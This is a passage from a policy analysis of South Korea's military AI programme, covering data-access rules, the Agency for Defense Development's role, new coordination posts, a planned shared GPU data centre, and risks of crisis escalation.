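Kim argued in 2023 that the rules for closed networks prevented the military from building up large data sets. Even a commercial security product had to go through a check that took more than three months. Kim also cited an expert survey that put South Korea 4.1 years behind the United States in defence AI and 2.4 years behind in civilian AI. These estimates are rough and now dated, but they help explain why the military wants civilian tools. The complaint persisted in 2025, when the National Center for Technology Strategy's *Defense Tech News & Issue* carried an article whose title translates roughly as "The paradox of separation: security was kept, but innovation moved further away".

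The government's answer is to build "data safe zones" at five sites. Choi describes them as closed research environments where companies and institutes can analyse military data stripped of identifying details. Removing those details should work well for maintenance or personnel records, but it will be harder for a radar recording of an enemy missile, because the signal itself is secret and without it there would be nothing to analyse.

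As a state laboratory, ADD has a clear advantage here. It can train a model on the original recording without giving it to a company, keep the data when a contract ends, and work on problems that have no civilian market. It does not have to write all its own software to do this. Its in-house chatbot and the MakinaRocks platform both bring civilian software into ADD's network, so the data can stay where they are. But outsiders cannot easily check the results, and ADD may not notice when a company has a better method.

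### Who is in charge

Kim reported that the ministry's AI work had been slow because it was scattered among the services and agencies, with no body to coordinate it. The Defense AI Center was meant to solve this by linking the work of the services, DAPA and the research institutes. That role is much larger than the laboratory tasks the ministry announced in 2024.

The Defense AI Center does not seem to have filled the need for a single lead body. Choi found that critics were still blaming slow progress on the lack of one almost two years after the center opened. Their criticism is mainly of the ministry, not ADD.

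On 2 January 2026 the ministry took on more of the coordination itself by creating a deputy minister's post to oversee the use of AI across defence and a Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau for policy and data. The government's National AI Strategy Committee also planned a "Chief AI Officer for Defense". The new posts could end the confusion or add to it, depending on whether one of these officials can move money and data between the services and ADD when they disagree. Choi does not describe such a power.

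### The shared data centre

The ministry's plan for a joint AI data centre would address the scattering of both responsibility and computers. 강 reported in October 2026 that the general defence network, the battlefield network, the weapons research network and various standalone networks each have their own AI hardware. The ministry wants to pool large numbers of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and assign them to each network as needed. A "data hub" would collect data from the services and check its quality.

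If weapons researchers need 100 processors this week and a command staff needs 100 next week, the military could serve both with a shared pool of 100 instead of buying 200 for separate systems. At the August seminar, Im Seong-ha (임성하) of SK Telecom described a financial group that had pooled its processors. The group cut the total cost of owning its AI infrastructure by about 12% and reduced the wait for computing power from months to minutes.

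A military pool will probably save less time, because someone has to make sure that no data remain on a processor before it moves from a secret network to a less secret one. The ministry is still reviewing these security requirements, along with the centre's size, location and cost. ADD will have to rely on existing computers until the ministry has built the centre.

### Choi's assessment of benefits and risks

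Better coordination and faster computers would not make military AI safe. Choi does see benefits in it, because AI can improve surveillance, recognise targets and help commanders make decisions, which could strengthen deterrence against North Korea. Choi does not think AI clearly favours attack or defence, since the same abilities help with both.

Choi's main concern is that AI could turn a crisis into a war in three ways:

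- An imperfect system may misread events and lead to an escalation that nobody intended.
- Faster decisions may bring an earlier start to the fighting and leave less time to communicate with the other side.
- A highly connected force depends on a few network hubs. If North Korea jams one of them in a limited attack, South Korea or the United States may take it for the start of a larger one and respond too strongly.

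The danger is greatest where nuclear weapons are involved. South Korea's "Kill Chain", its plan for striking North Korean missiles before launch, is to use AI to identify targets and speed up decisions. A false alarm could provoke the nuclear attack the system is meant to prevent.

Choi's assessment covers South Korea's military as a whole and does not evaluate any ADD system, but it is relevant to ADD's work on planning software. If the software produces a plan an hour sooner, commanders can spend the hour checking its estimates of enemy positions, or they can attack an hour earlier. Choi's second risk arises only if they attack earlier, so it depends largely on the armed forces' rules for using the software.
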